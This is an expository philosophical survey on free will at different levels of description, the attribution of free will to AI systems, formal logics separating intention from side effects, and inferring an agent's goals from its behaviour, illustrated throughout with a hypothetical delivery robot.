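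### Whether the robot could take the other path

Critics object that the model shows two descriptions to be consistent without showing that an agent can do anything about it. They ask what it means for several physical states to share an agential state. If it means that the agent cannot tell those states apart, then only one future is really available and the agent does not know which. Free will would then be an illusion caused by missing information.

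If it means instead that the agent can bring about any of the futures, that ability needs explaining. To turn right in h1, the robot would have to do something its program excludes, replace its past with that of h3, or switch into h3 itself, where the destination has been B since before the robot left the dock. Neither robots nor people can do any of these things.

At every moment the robot is in exactly one fine state, which records its place. The fine history therefore fixes every place the robot will ever be in, so the objection holds however far ahead anyone can predict. List would answer that he accepts determinism at the lower level, and that indeterminism at the agential level means only that the *agential* state leaves the next agential states open. This answer defends his definition, but it does not explain how an agent could make an alternative happen.

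Peck (2018) argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that the alternatives are merely hypothetical. Older compatibilists took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. List wants more, and so do *libertarians*, who think that free will exists and requires several possible futures with the same past and laws. But List's alternatives share only their agential past. The robot could have turned right in h1 only in the sense that it would have done so if its memory had held something else.

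Peck introduces "meta-levels", which consider the coarse and fine descriptions together. Given both the robot's place and its fine state, only one future is possible. Peck notes that List could still insist that free will belongs only to the agential level. They would then disagree about whether one may ignore the fine description when asking what the robot can do.

A more cautious response is to suspend judgement. Nobody has a working translation from the language of physics into the language of beliefs and choices, so perhaps nobody can yet say whether human freedom and physical determinism conflict. This may be reasonable for people, but it does not help with the robot, because the abstraction map already provides such a translation.

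### Whether the alternative is only ignorance

Wright tests the model on a machine that fires atoms at a narrow slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green one if it hits the surface around the slit. The machine is deterministic, and tiny differences between firings determine whether each atom passes through. In a description that records only firings and lights, either light may follow a firing.

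Now suppose that a detector measures one atom just after its release and shows that it will pass through. Wright thinks that nobody would still say that *this* atom could turn on the green light. They could say only that the light sometimes comes on. Similarly, an engineer who has read "A, high" in the robot's memory can say that robots like it sometimes turn right, but she would not say that this one could now turn right.

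Wright's argument about people has the same structure. A man in London wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester, then stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of his body could not have been anywhere else on Saturday. If they could not, neither could his body, and if his body could not, neither could he. The disputed step is from the atoms to the body, because it connects two levels. List has criticised an older argument for incompatibilism because it mixes physical and agential terms in a single claim about what anyone could have done. Wright replies that his own step only joins two claims with "if", which List allows, and that the example of the atom and its lights shows why people accept such steps.

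List's top-down argument distinguishes people from lights, since nobody needs beliefs and goals to explain a light. But Wright sees no reason why this difference in explanation should change what is possible for physical machines, including human bodies.

### Nondeterminism as a limit on measurement

*The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (Bjorndahl 2018) presents a logic for the view that alternatives come from missing information. Standard logics of programs assume, without explaining it, that a program may have several outcomes. In Bjorndahl's models, each state x has exactly one outcome, f(x), and a program is nondeterministic only relative to what someone could measure beforehand.

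He does not count every case of ignorance as nondeterminism. A program that looks up an entry in a database isn't nondeterministic just because its user has not read the database. A random number generator is different, because its user has no way to find out the next number in advance. An outcome is therefore possible only if *no available measurement could rule it out*:

"π may result in φ" is true at x exactly when every measurement result that is correct at x also fits some state y for which φ is true at f(y).

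The table applies this definition to the robot's turn.

| What one can measure at the dock | Stored values with which a right turn is possible |
|---|---|
| Place only | all four combinations |
| Place and battery | A and high, or B and high |
| Place, battery and destination | B and high |

Bjorndahl calls a process deterministic if one could have worked out, by measuring beforehand, anything one could measure afterwards. He represents measurements using topology, a branch of mathematics in which this condition is continuity. For the technician, the robot's turn is deterministic if the battery is low, because she can predict that the robot will go left. If the battery is high, the turn is nondeterministic, because she cannot find out which way the robot will go until it has turned.

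Bjorndahl proves that the basic axioms for programs that always produce an outcome are the same whether nondeterminism is fundamental or reflects a limit on measurement. The same formulas in that basic language are valid on both readings, so we cannot use the logic to decide which reading is right.

His account requires someone to specify which measurements count as available, and he accepts that sufficiently powerful tools might make any process deterministic. The right turn in h1 is possible if observers can only watch the hall, but impossible if they can connect a laptop to the robot's memory. For List, by contrast, a new measuring device would change what an agent can do only if it also changed the best theory of the agent.

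### What blame requires

Much of the debate about free will is about when people deserve blame. Wright argues that a theory can explain behaviour without justifying it. An anthropologist can explain a ritual by citing people's belief in a god, even if no such god exists. Similarly, economists may need to assume that people have options, but those options may not be the kind that would make blame fair.

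List replied to Wright in correspondence that responsibility also belongs to the agential level, so its empirical conditions should be assessed there. Wright agrees that we discuss responsibility in terms of agents. But ordinary blame may still presuppose a stronger kind of alternative that determinism rules out, and we couldn't tell from List's argument whether it does.

Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, tests the connection with blame. Charlie and Dadi are physicists who each kill a rival, Afia, to stop her winning the Nobel Prize. They have the same desires and doubts, and they form the same intention. The only difference is that Charlie's initial desire could have had either of two physical forms, one of which would have led him to spare her, while Dadi's could have had only one. On List's definition, Charlie could have done otherwise and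 Dadi could not.

Menges finds it implausible that Charlie deserves blame but Dadi does not. The physical state that would have saved Afia never occurred in either case, and it is hard to see why its mere possibility should matter morally. A defender of List could say that multiple realizability is morally relevant, but Menges knows of no argument for this.

Menges also disputes List's claim to capture what people ordinarily mean by "could have done otherwise". List imagines a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted differently, and a philosopher who answers "no" by citing the murderer's whole microphysical history. The philosopher has plainly misunderstood the judge. Menges replies that the judge has a legal question in mind, and that other people may mean something else.

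Suppose someone asks whether Afia, before she became a physicist, could have become a lawyer. They may want to know whether she had the talent, whether a legal career was consistent with her state of mind at the time, or whether a course of events leading to that career was actually open to her. If determinism is true, the answer to the last question is no.

Menges recommends deciding what kind of control blame requires before looking for it in psychology. Similarly, one can decide what a description of the robot is for before looking for a choice in it. A description that records only places is enough for planning traffic in the hall, but not for finding out why this robot failed to reach room B.

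### Genuine chance

The physicist Hans Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller look for alternatives in the fine description itself. In *A Chance for Attributable Agency* (2015), they hold that physics gives excellent reasons to believe the world is indeterministic, and they see no use for an account of agency that assumes determinism. List thinks the question is still open in physics, since quantum mechanics also has deterministic interpretations. He adds that a random event in the brain would not be a choice.

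The *replay argument* makes this worry about randomness more precise. If we ran the same situation 100 times from exactly the same starting state, and the agent did one thing 70 times and something else 30 times, the outcome would seem to be a matter of chance and not due to the agent.

Briegel and Müller answer with *projective simulation*, a model of a learning machine. The machine's memory is a network of short remembered episodes, or clips. A perception activates one clip, which activates another at random, and so on until a clip triggers a movement. If the movement brings a reward, the transitions that led to it become more likely. The machine can also vary and combine clips at random, producing clips of episodes that never happened.

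One can combine the probabilities of all these steps into a single probability for each movement, but Briegel and Müller argue that this leaves out the agent. Each step is random, but its probability depends on what the machine has done and learned, so the resulting movement belongs to the machine in a way that the result of a coin toss would not. If the delivery robot worked like this, both turns might be open even in a complete description, and the designer could not determine the robot's next turn from its memory.

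They also concede that a deterministic pseudo-random number generator would produce similar behaviour in most situations. They say such a generator might even be enough for agency in a deterministic world. They regard its deterministic workings as irrelevant to understanding what the agent does. This brings them closer to List, because the explanation then depends on how the memory works, not on whether the randomness is genuine.

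### Free will in AI systems

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his approach to machines. An AI system has free will, in what he calls a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense, if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent.
- It can choose between alternative possibilities.
- It has control over the resulting actions.

List's test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system in this way. It does not depend on whether the system's algorithms are indeterministic or its behavior is unpredictable. An earlier version of the paper (List 2024) set a stricter test, which asked whether this view of the system was "explanatorily indispensable". The delivery robot clearly fails the stricter test, because its program is a two-line rule. Whether it also fails the later test depends on whether convenience counts as a good explanatory reason.

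More capable systems may meet all three conditions for free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela studied two agents that run on large language models and concluded that generative AI meets them.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because they describe only *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without a human intervening at the time. On this account, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which in turn requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and to reasons. The paper classifies all current AI systems, including the most advanced language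 models, as having only functional autonomy.

Their practical worry is that developers could avoid blame by claiming that the system made the decision. But that would not follow from List's view. According to Menges, List treats free will as a necessary condition for responsibility, so having it would not by itself make a system responsible. The system's free will also would not excuse the developers, just as an employee's free will does not excuse a manager who gives a dangerous order.

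The critique also cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. List can accept these results, because they show how people use the term, while he proposes a technical use. The harder question is whether revising one's goals requires consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* answers that it does, because values have to matter to an agent and nothing can matter to an agent without feelings. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would reject the second premise.

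### Ignorance or explanation

List and his critics can agree about every history in the robot's table. The central question is why a description merges certain states. It may do so because an observer cannot tell them apart, or because the best explanation of the system does not depend on the difference between them.

In a deterministic system, a coarse description leaves alternatives open only if it merges states that have different coarse futures. The detail it omits therefore affects what happens next, so calling that detail unimportant is not enough. List has to show that it does not belong in an explanation of the agent, even though it affects behaviour.

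For the delivery robot this fails. Someone at the dock who knows only the table does best to predict a left turn, and is right with probability 5/8. If they also know the destination, they can predict left for A and right for B, and are right with probability 7/8. If they know the battery level too, they are always right. The details that improve the prediction are the robot's goal and its need for power, which an explanation of it as an agent would cite anyway. The coarse description therefore leaves out what explains the right turn in h1.

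List's case is stronger for a slightly different robot. Suppose two equally short corridors lead to room A, and the robot takes the north corridor if a counter in its memory is even and the south corridor if it is odd. An engineer who reads the counter can predict the corridor but learns nothing more about what the robot is trying to do. She would still explain its trip by saying that it was going to A. A description of the robot's goal, battery and map allows either corridor, even if the observer knows everything.

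This robot also shows a drawback of the alternative. Nothing about its goal explains why it took the north corridor rather than the south one, although List expects explanations of agents to be contrastive. Peck raises a similar problem for people. If two people have the same agential past and then act differently, the difference seems to come from their physical states and not from anything they wanted or believed. List could reply that reasons may make an action likely without making it certain. If the counter sent the robot down the quieter corridor nine times out of ten, a goal of avoiding people could explain why it usually went that way.

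For people, the evidence would have to come from psychology. If researchers kept finding motives and beliefs that predicted choices until no alternatives remained, the earlier alternatives would have only reflected gaps in the theory. If the remaining differences in choice depended only on physical details that correspond to no motive or belief, List's categories would be better supported. With an AI system, an engineer can often test this directly by changing one stored value at a time. If the value that switches the system's action encodes a goal, the coarse description has left out part of the agent. If the value is only the seed of a random number generator, both actions remain open in List's sense.

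## Defining intention inside the model

An engineer who says that a stored value encodes a goal needs a definition of having a goal or an intention. Action and knowledge are not enough to define intention, because an agent can knowingly bring about a side effect without intending it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's *A Stit Logic of Intentionality* (2023) retells an example logicians often use, in which a man goes to the dentist for a filling. He has never heard of anaesthetics, so he expects the filling to hurt. He is willing to put up with the pain, but he would deny that he intends it.

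The delivery robot can be in a similar position. Suppose its destination is A, its battery is low, and the charger is in the left-hand corridor, where nobody can get past a robot while it charges. The robot turns left to charge and knows that it will block the corridor, but it does not aim to do so.

The robot also needs an alternative. According to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), an agent intends an action only if it has at least two actions to choose from, so a climber who has no option but to let go of a rope does not intend to let go. The original robot never has two options in its fine description, so the test uses the redesigned robot, which compares its options before it moves.

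| History | What the robot does at the dock | Charging at time 2? | Corridor at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 | turns left | yes | blocked |
| h5 | stays where it is | no | clear |
| h6 | turns right, to a second charger in an alcove | yes | clear |

The model includes h6 only if the hall has a second charger. In h2 the robot sees to it that it charges and that the corridor is blocked. It does both knowingly and could knowingly have prevented both by staying at the dock. The formulas for action and knowledge therefore cannot separate its purpose from the side effect.

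A good definition should also distinguish means from side effects. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. Dropping the bomb is a means, and destroying the school is a side effect. Singh, in *Intentions*, reports Bratman's view that someone who intends an end should also intend whatever they believe is a necessary means to it. Intending the expected side effects as well would only distract them. If the robot has only one charger, its left turn is a means and the blocked corridor is a side effect.

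Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion called *oblique intent*, which *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes. Under this doctrine, people also intend the side effects of an intended result if those side effects were extremely likely, so the robot does intend to block the corridor. The logics below are meant to capture a narrower notion, closer to purpose, as is the causal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

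### Selected histories

Belief-desire-intention logics select some of the possible futures and say that the agent intends whatever holds in all of them. In the version by Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, each possible world is a whole tree of futures. The branches of a tree represent the agent's choices, and the different trees represent its uncertainty. At any moment the agent believes some worlds possible, wants to bring some about and has committed itself to achieving some. The last group, the *intention-accessible* worlds, gives the truth condition:

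INTEND(φ) is true at (w, t) exactly when φ is true at (w′, t) for every world w′ that is intention-accessible from (w, t).

In one example, a politician called Phil can stand for the House, stand for the Senate or retire. All three options are branches in the worlds he believes possible. He does not seriously consider retiring, so the worlds he wants do not have that branch. He then weighs the other two options by probability and payoff and keeps only the best. The worlds with only that branch left are his intention-accessible worlds.

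This pruning causes a problem in the robot's case. With one charger, the robot blocks the corridor on every branch where it charges. If it charges on all the branches that remain after pruning, it also blocks the corridor on all of them, so it counts as intending to block it. A second charger helps only until the robot settles on the left turn, because it then prunes h6.

Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their conditions linking beliefs, goals and intentions are very strong, and say they have relaxed them elsewhere to solve some problems of this kind. With looser conditions, the intention-accessible worlds could include a future that the robot believes is impossible, in which it charges on the left and people can still walk past.

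Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque also start from selected worlds, but they require an intention to be a *persistent* goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. If the robot learned that charging would not block the corridor, it would still want to charge but would have no reason to want the corridor blocked. Blocking the corridor is therefore not a persistent goal. This argument works only if the robot could stop believing that charging blocks the corridor. Singh objects that in Cohen and Levesque's theory an agent that persists is bound to succeed, although a real agent may persist without knowing how to get what it wants.

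Singh's own definition selects histories by the agent's strategy, such as "get to a charger":

Agent i intends φ at a moment if and only if i has a strategy at that moment and φ eventually occurs on every history through that moment on which i successfully carries out the strategy.

If there are two chargers, the strategy succeeds on h2 and h6. The robot intends to charge, but it does not intend to turn left or to block the corridor. In a similar example from Singh, someone loading paper into a photocopier knowingly picks up one particular ream, but never intended to use that ream rather than another.

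If there is only one charger, the strategy succeeds only on h2, so the robot intends everything that must happen there, including the blockage. Its beliefs make no difference, so it would intend to block the corridor even if it had no information about corridors. An agent whose strategy cannot succeed intends everything, even contradictions, unless the modeller excludes such strategies.

Singh accepts that people do not intend every logical consequence of what they intend. He argues, however, that someone observing a system from the outside has no principled way to separate a result from its logical consequences, because no action could achieve the result without them. He still regards this as a shortcoming for anyone who wants to clarify what intentions are. He also reports that the computer scientist Robert Boyer suggested checking whether each conclusion drawn from such a theory improperly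 relies on the inference that an agent intends the consequences of what it intends.

### Intention as a way of acting

The definitions so far describe intention as an agent's state of mind before it acts. Broersen's *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) instead analyses what it means to do something intentionally. Its motivation comes from criminal law, where one textbook distinguishes five degrees of intent in current American law. Broersen separates the choices an agent objectively makes, those it knows or believes it is making, and those it makes intentionally.

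In the notation used earlier, these are [i stit]φ, K[i stit]φ and I[i stit]φ. A standard relational truth condition for the last is:

I[i stit]φ is true at (m, h) exactly when [i stit]φ is true at every moment-history pair that fits what agent i intends at (m, h).

A known side effect is then something the agent does knowingly but not intentionally, written K[i stit]φ ∧ ¬I[i stit]φ. To ensure that agents know what they do intentionally, a modeller can require that every pair compatible with the agent's knowledge also fits its intention.

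When the robot turns left, h2 is the only history consistent with what it knows. If both h2 and h6 fit its intention, then it charges intentionally but blocks the corridor knowingly and not intentionally, which is the right result. But this result depends on the modeller's decision that h6 fits the intention, which the table of histories doesn't require.

### Open sets of histories

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give these sets more structure. They begin with the agent's *ex ante information set*, which contains every moment-history pair consistent with what the agent knows before it acts. If there are two chargers, the robot's set at the dock is {h2, h5, h6}, written without the moment because all three pairs share it.

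The modeller then chooses a *topology* on this set. A topology is a collection of subsets, called *open sets*, that includes the empty set and the whole set, every union of its members and the intersection of any two of them. Each nonempty open set represents a *present-directed intention*, an intention about what the agent is doing now rather than a plan for later. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, states the truth condition:

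Iφ is true at (m, h) exactly when φ is true at every pair in some nonempty open set.

Any two nonempty open sets must overlap, so the agent's intentions are consistent. The open sets must also be the same at every pair in the ex ante information set, so the agent knows what it intends. The open sets therefore don't depend on which action the agent takes. A robot that intends to charge has that intention even in h5, where it stays at the dock.

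Since having an intention does not guarantee acting on it, Ramírez Abarca combines three conditions in his formula for *motivational* responsibility:

K[i stit]φ ∧ I[i stit]φ ∧ ◇K[i stit]¬φ.

The formula describes an agent who knowingly sees to it that φ, intends to see to it, and could knowingly have prevented it. Without the intention condition, the formula describes *informational* responsibility.

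Suppose there are two chargers and the robot intends only to charge. Its nonempty open sets are {h2, h6} and {h2, h5, h6}. The robot charges in every history in {h2, h6}, so it intends to charge. The corridor is blocked only in h2, and neither open set lies inside {h2}, so the robot does not intend to block the corridor. In h2 it has informational but not motivational responsibility for the blockage.

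If there is only one charger, the nonempty open sets are {h2} and {h2, h5}, and the robot does intend to block the corridor. More generally, if an agent knows before acting that φ cannot happen without ψ, it cannot intend φ without intending ψ. Because the whole information set is open, the agent also intends everything it already knows to be unavoidable, so the robot intends the charger to be in the left-hand corridor.

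Ramírez Abarca and Broersen defend part of this result. They argue that the side-effect problem concerns consequences that an agent merely believes will follow. They doubt that a patient could intend a filling without intending the pain if he knew for certain that a painless filling was impossible in every configuration of the world. But such a patient might still wish that painless fillings existed, and the definition treats him the same as a patient who goes to the dentist in order to suffer.

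### When two descriptions hold on the same histories

With only one charger, "the robot turns left", "the robot charges" and "the robot blocks the corridor" are all true on h2 and on no other history. They describe a means, an end and a side effect, respectively, but a definition that considers only which histories make a statement true must treat all three alike. Adding h6 separates the end from the side effect, but the robot's purpose should not depend on whether there is a charger in the alcove.

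In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that an agent can intend one of two statements and not the other even when it knows that they are true in exactly the same situations. An account that allows this is *hyperintensional*. In one of their examples, a citizen pays her taxes to avoid legal trouble. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so she knows that her taxes are paid exactly when they are spent on ceremonies. She intends to pay but need not intend to fund the ceremonies. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the difference by control, since she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money.

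The model's definition of intention builds on a proposal by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who treat an intention as an answer to the question "what to do?" They represent that question by a partition, which divides worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. An agent intends φ only if φ is true in all the worlds the agent has selected and the partition is fine enough to settle what φ is about.

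Suppose there are two chargers and the robot's question is whether to charge, which divides the histories into the groups {h2, h6} and {h5}. Even if the robot has selected only h2, it does not intend to block the corridor, because the corridor is blocked in one history in the first group and clear in the other. If there is only one charger, charging and blocking divide the histories in the same way, so the robot intends both or neither.

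Khaitovich and Özgün illustrate the same weakness with a ticket clerk. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), and the clerk has to find it in a pile of 48. The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but he is only looking for the number. He intends to hand over a ticket for train (2;13) but has no intention about the platform or the time. The partition cannot represent this difference, because the number determines the platform and time, and vice versa.

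Their solution is to treat decision problems as basic objects instead of defining them by sets of worlds. A function s gives, for each statement, the problems that it would at least partly solve. The operation ⊕ combines two problems into a larger one, and anything that partly solves a problem also partly solves every larger problem that contains it. At a world w, R(w) is the set of worlds where the agent's intention is satisfied, and f(w) is the problem that the agent is working on. Then:

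Iφ is true at w exactly when φ is true throughout R(w) and f(w) belongs to s(φ).

Let a be the robot's problem of how to get power, b the problem of whether to keep the corridor clear, and c = a ⊕ b. Turning left and charging both help to solve a and c, while blocking the corridor helps to solve b and c. If the robot is working on a, it intends to turn left and to charge but not to block the corridor, even when h2 is its only selected history. This definition therefore passes the test with only one charger.

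Intentions still obey some logical rules under this definition. An agent cannot intend both φ and ¬φ, and it intends "φ and ψ" exactly when it intends each of them. It also intends any necessary consequence of its intentions that partly solves its current problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that a short list of axioms yields exactly the valid formulas.

The last of these rules leads to an awkward result. Suppose a designer improves the robot so that it considers people in the corridor as well as its battery, which means it is now working on c. If it decides that it has to charge anyway, it counts as intending to block the corridor, even though it regards the blockage as a drawback. A careless robot that makes the same left turn does not count as intending this. The modeller cannot avoid this result by saying that only a clear corridor solves b, because s always assigns the same problems to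 a statement and its negation.

### Intentions stored in a program

A designer can also represent intentions explicitly, as data that the program uses to decide what to do. Baral and Gelfond (2005), in *Reasoning about intended actions*, write intended(a, i) to mean that an agent intends at time i to perform action a. The truth condition is:

A history satisfies intended(a, i) exactly when the agent performs action a at some time j ≥ i and a is impossible at every time from i until just before j.

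*An Application of ASP Theories of Intentions to Understanding Restaurant Scenarios* (2018) names two principles of intention. *Non-procrastination* means that an agent normally carries out an intended action as soon as it can. *Persistence* means that it normally keeps an intention it has not yet fulfilled. In one of Baral and Gelfond's examples, a woman tells her husband that she intends to leave work at five, but a meeting keeps her until half past. He concludes that she left at half past five.

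An intended sequence works the same way, except that each action becomes due when the previous one is complete. Suppose a robot intends at time 0 to turn left and then plug itself in. If another robot is using the charger at time 1 and leaves by time 2, the first robot plugs itself in at time 2. Every action in a history must also come from a recorded intention or event.

Baral and Gelfond translate these rules into a logic program. They prove that its solutions are exactly the histories that fit the record, if the record describes the starting state completely and no intended sequence repeats an action. A designer can therefore compute every history that fits the robot's intentions and check that the robot reaches the charger in all of them. She can also check a log. If the charger was free at time 1 but the robot did not plug itself in until time 2, the log conflicts with the intention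 she recorded or with her description of when the robot can charge.

The original theory has no explicit goals, so it cannot represent a robot that switches to another plan for the same goal. Baral and Gelfond note that an agent may look for alternatives if an action stays impossible for a long time. A later theory by Blount and colleagues adds goals. As *APIA* (2021) describes it, the agent can start or stop a plan, and outside events can make it adopt or abandon a goal. *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (2018) describes the agent's loop, in which it repeatedly observes the world, finds its intended action, attempts it and records the attempt. The two-level robot architecture of Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2019) also uses explicit intentions.

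An intention can also include a condition for stopping. Rodenhäuser's *Intentions in Interaction* represents intentions as sets of events and defines, for each event, when it can happen, what it changes and when the agent may drop the intention. For example, someone might intend to shout until a rescue team finds her. A similar condition would let the robot give up its intention to charge once its battery is full.

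Explicit intentions pass the corridor test. The robot's memory contains "charge" and not "block the corridor", so the robot intends only to charge. But this result depends on the programmer's choice of words. Naming the same action "block the corridor" would change the recorded intention without changing any of the robot's moves.

### What an outsider cannot check

Every definition relies on information about the agent that its visible movements do not supply.

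| Definition | What the modeller must know about the robot | What a bystander cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and Georgeff | Which futures it believes possible, wants and has committed to | Which options it considered and rejected |
| Cohen and Levesque | Its beliefs and goals, and when it would drop a goal | Whether it would stop wanting the corridor blocked if it learned something new |
| Singh | Its strategy | Whether the strategy is "get to a charger" or "turn left" |
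| Broersen | Which moment-history pairs fit its knowledge and its intention | Whether h6 would also have fitted its intention |
| Ramírez Abarca and Broersen | What it knew before acting, and the open sets | Which open sets it has |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | Its selected worlds and its decision problem | Whether it was deciding about the corridor |
| Baral and Gelfond | The actions it intends, and from what time | Whether a stored intention or some other rule produced the move |

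Suppose two robots both have a second charger available. One wants to charge, and its smallest nonempty open set is {h2, h6}. The other wants to block the corridor, and its smallest such set is {h2}. Both know the same facts and turn left, so a log of this trip would be the same for either robot.

Rodenhäuser shows what an observer can learn from an action if she already knows the intention behind it. Jane knows that a boy called Ian intends to get some chocolate and that he knows which of two drawers it is in. The other drawer contains recipe books the same size as the chocolate. She sees him take something from the top drawer and infers that the recipe books are in the bottom one. Her reasoning depends on knowing what Ian intends and on the model's assumption that he acts on his intentions and makes no mistakes. If she didn't know his intention, she could not tell whether he wanted chocolate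 or a recipe.

Access to the robot's memory helps most if the program stores intentions explicitly, because an engineer can look them up. For the other definitions, someone must first explain how the stored values determine the selected histories, the open sets or the decision problem. Even an explicit entry is not enough to establish an intention if the program never uses it. For example, if no instruction reads a variable called "goal", changing its value from "charge" to "block" would not change what the robot does.

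## Inferring an intention from observed behaviour

An observer who cannot read the robot's memory has to reason from its behaviour. This takes four steps:

1. Fix which events the observer can see, such as turns and stops.
2. List the candidate goals and give each one a probability before the robot moves.
3. Compute how far the observed events favour each goal over the others.
4. Where watching cannot separate two goals, change the robot's surroundings so that the two lead to different behaviour.

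The candidate goals here are the robot's two possible destinations. The observer is trying to infer a stored value, so readers can follow every step even if they doubt that this value amounts to an intention.

### The robot's goal, event by event

The third step uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds:

P(A | event) / P(B | event) = P(A) / P(B) × P(event | A) / P(event | B).

The destinations are equally likely at first, so the odds of A to B are 1. A robot bound for A always turns left, but one bound for B turns left only if its battery is low, which has probability 1/4. A left turn therefore multiplies the odds by 4, and the bystander's probability for A rises to 4/5.

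After turning left, a robot bound for A stops at the charger with probability 1/4, and a robot bound for B always stops there. If the bystander then sees the robot stop at the charger, the odds that it is bound for A fall back to 1, and the probability to 1/2.

| What the observer has seen | Histories left | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander: robot at the dock | h1, h2, h3, h4 | 1/2 |
| Bystander: left turn | h1, h2, h4 | 4/5 |
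| Bystander: left turn, then charger | h2, h4 | 1/2 |
| Technician: high battery, left turn | h1 | 1 |
| Technician: low battery, left turn | h2, h4 | 1/2 |

With a low battery, the turn gives the technician no new information.

The bystander's conclusion depends on which destinations he considers as well as on the arithmetic. Suppose the robot might also be going to a storeroom on the left, and the bystander gives all three destinations equal probability. After a left turn, the probability of A is only 4/9, because the robot would be just as likely to turn left if it were going to the storeroom. If the bystander had not considered the storeroom, he could not have inferred it from any number of left turns.

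### Adding a second charger

The technician who sees a low battery keeps her probability at 1/2 until the robot reaches a room. She can find out sooner by putting a second charger on the right-hand branch before the robot leaves. This assumes that the robot uses the charger on its route, which requires a new program that looks up chargers on a map.

History h7 replaces h4. In h7 the robot is bound for room B with a low battery, turns right, charges there and then goes on to B. After a left turn only h1 and h2 remain, so both observers assign probability 1 to A. When the observers only watched, the two low-battery trips stayed in one cell until the robot arrived, whereas the intervention splits that cell at the first turn.

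This certainty depends on the assumption about the robot. Let q be the probability that the robot knows about the new charger and uses it. Otherwise it turns left as before. The bystander's probability for A after a left turn is then 4/(5 − q), which is 4/5 if q = 0, 8/9 if q = 1/2, and 1 only if q = 1. A left turn could also come from a robot bound for B with an old map, so the experiment tests the robot's goal and its information together.

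### Records that can stand for an intention

The calculation used a table that already connects goals with behaviour. An observer without such a table has to discover the connection from records. *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions* (Jonker, Treur and de Vries, 2002) gives criteria for when a statement about an agent's past inputs and outputs may represent a mental state.

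Belief is the simplest case. The agent believes a fact if it has received input that the fact holds and no contrary input since. A statement represents an intention to perform an action, given some opportunity, if it meets two conditions in every recorded history:

- *Sufficiency*: whenever the statement is true and the agent believes that the opportunity exists, the action follows at some later time.
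- *Necessity*: whenever the action occurs, there was an earlier time at which the statement was true and the agent believed that the opportunity existed.

In the example, an observer has four records of an animal that sometimes sees food, which is sometimes behind a screen. In three of them, the animal sees food disappear and return, and it eats once the screen is gone. In the fourth, food appears and stays, and the animal never eats. The statement "food is visible now, and the animal has seen food disappear" meets both conditions when the opportunity is that there is no screen.

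Four records are not enough to decide, though, because the statement "Food is visible now, and was also visible at time 0 or time 1" also meets both conditions without mentioning disappearance. The observer needs a fifth record in which one statement is true and the other is false.

A desire leads to an intention in the same way, given an additional reason. Jonker and colleagues describe an employee who tries to avoid urgent tasks that come without warning. His desire becomes an intention if he believes colleagues are able and free to do the task, and he refuses the task if he believes his own diary is full. His manager can intervene at each stage by warning him early, telling him that only he has the expertise, or moving another task out of his diary.

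For the delivery robot, the record would have to include the orders it receives. If nothing ever blocks the way, "The last order was for room A" then represents an intention to enter room A, because the robot enters that room after every such order and never without one. "The robot has turned left" fails the sufficiency condition because of h4. The bystander cannot apply the better criterion without seeing the orders. Jonker and colleagues assume that the observer already knows which events are the agent's observations and which are its actions, and they call this a severe assumption. They also assume that two copies of an agent with the same history of inputs end up in the same internal state.

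The criteria do not separate purposes from side effects. If the redesigned robot has only one charger and always goes there when its battery is low, blocking the corridor, the statement "the battery is low" represents an intention to charge. It also represents an intention to block the corridor, if the observer lists that among the robot's actions. Jonker and colleagues allow the necessity condition to be dropped for agents that also act unintentionally, but this does not solve the problem, because the robot still blocks the corridor whenever its battery is low.

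An engineer can apply the same conditions to a stored variable, but the conditions require only that the variable accompany the action over time. Jonker and colleagues do not claim that the variable causes the action. A variable that no instruction reads could therefore meet the conditions if it happened to copy the destination.

### Agents and devices

Someone who thinks that the robot only follows its program will object that the observer should not have assumed a goal in the first place. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this disagreement into a comparison of probabilities. A *device* explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* explanation names a function that the system tries to maximise and predicts that it will usually take one of the best available actions. If both kinds of explanation start with probability 1/2, then

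P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the average probability that explanations of that kind give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand.

They discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish would not explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which chose moves in the game of Go, is much simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers.

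In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device and one that headed for a balloon as an agent. With a further adjustment, it also classified a triangle that occasionally switched balloons as an agent.

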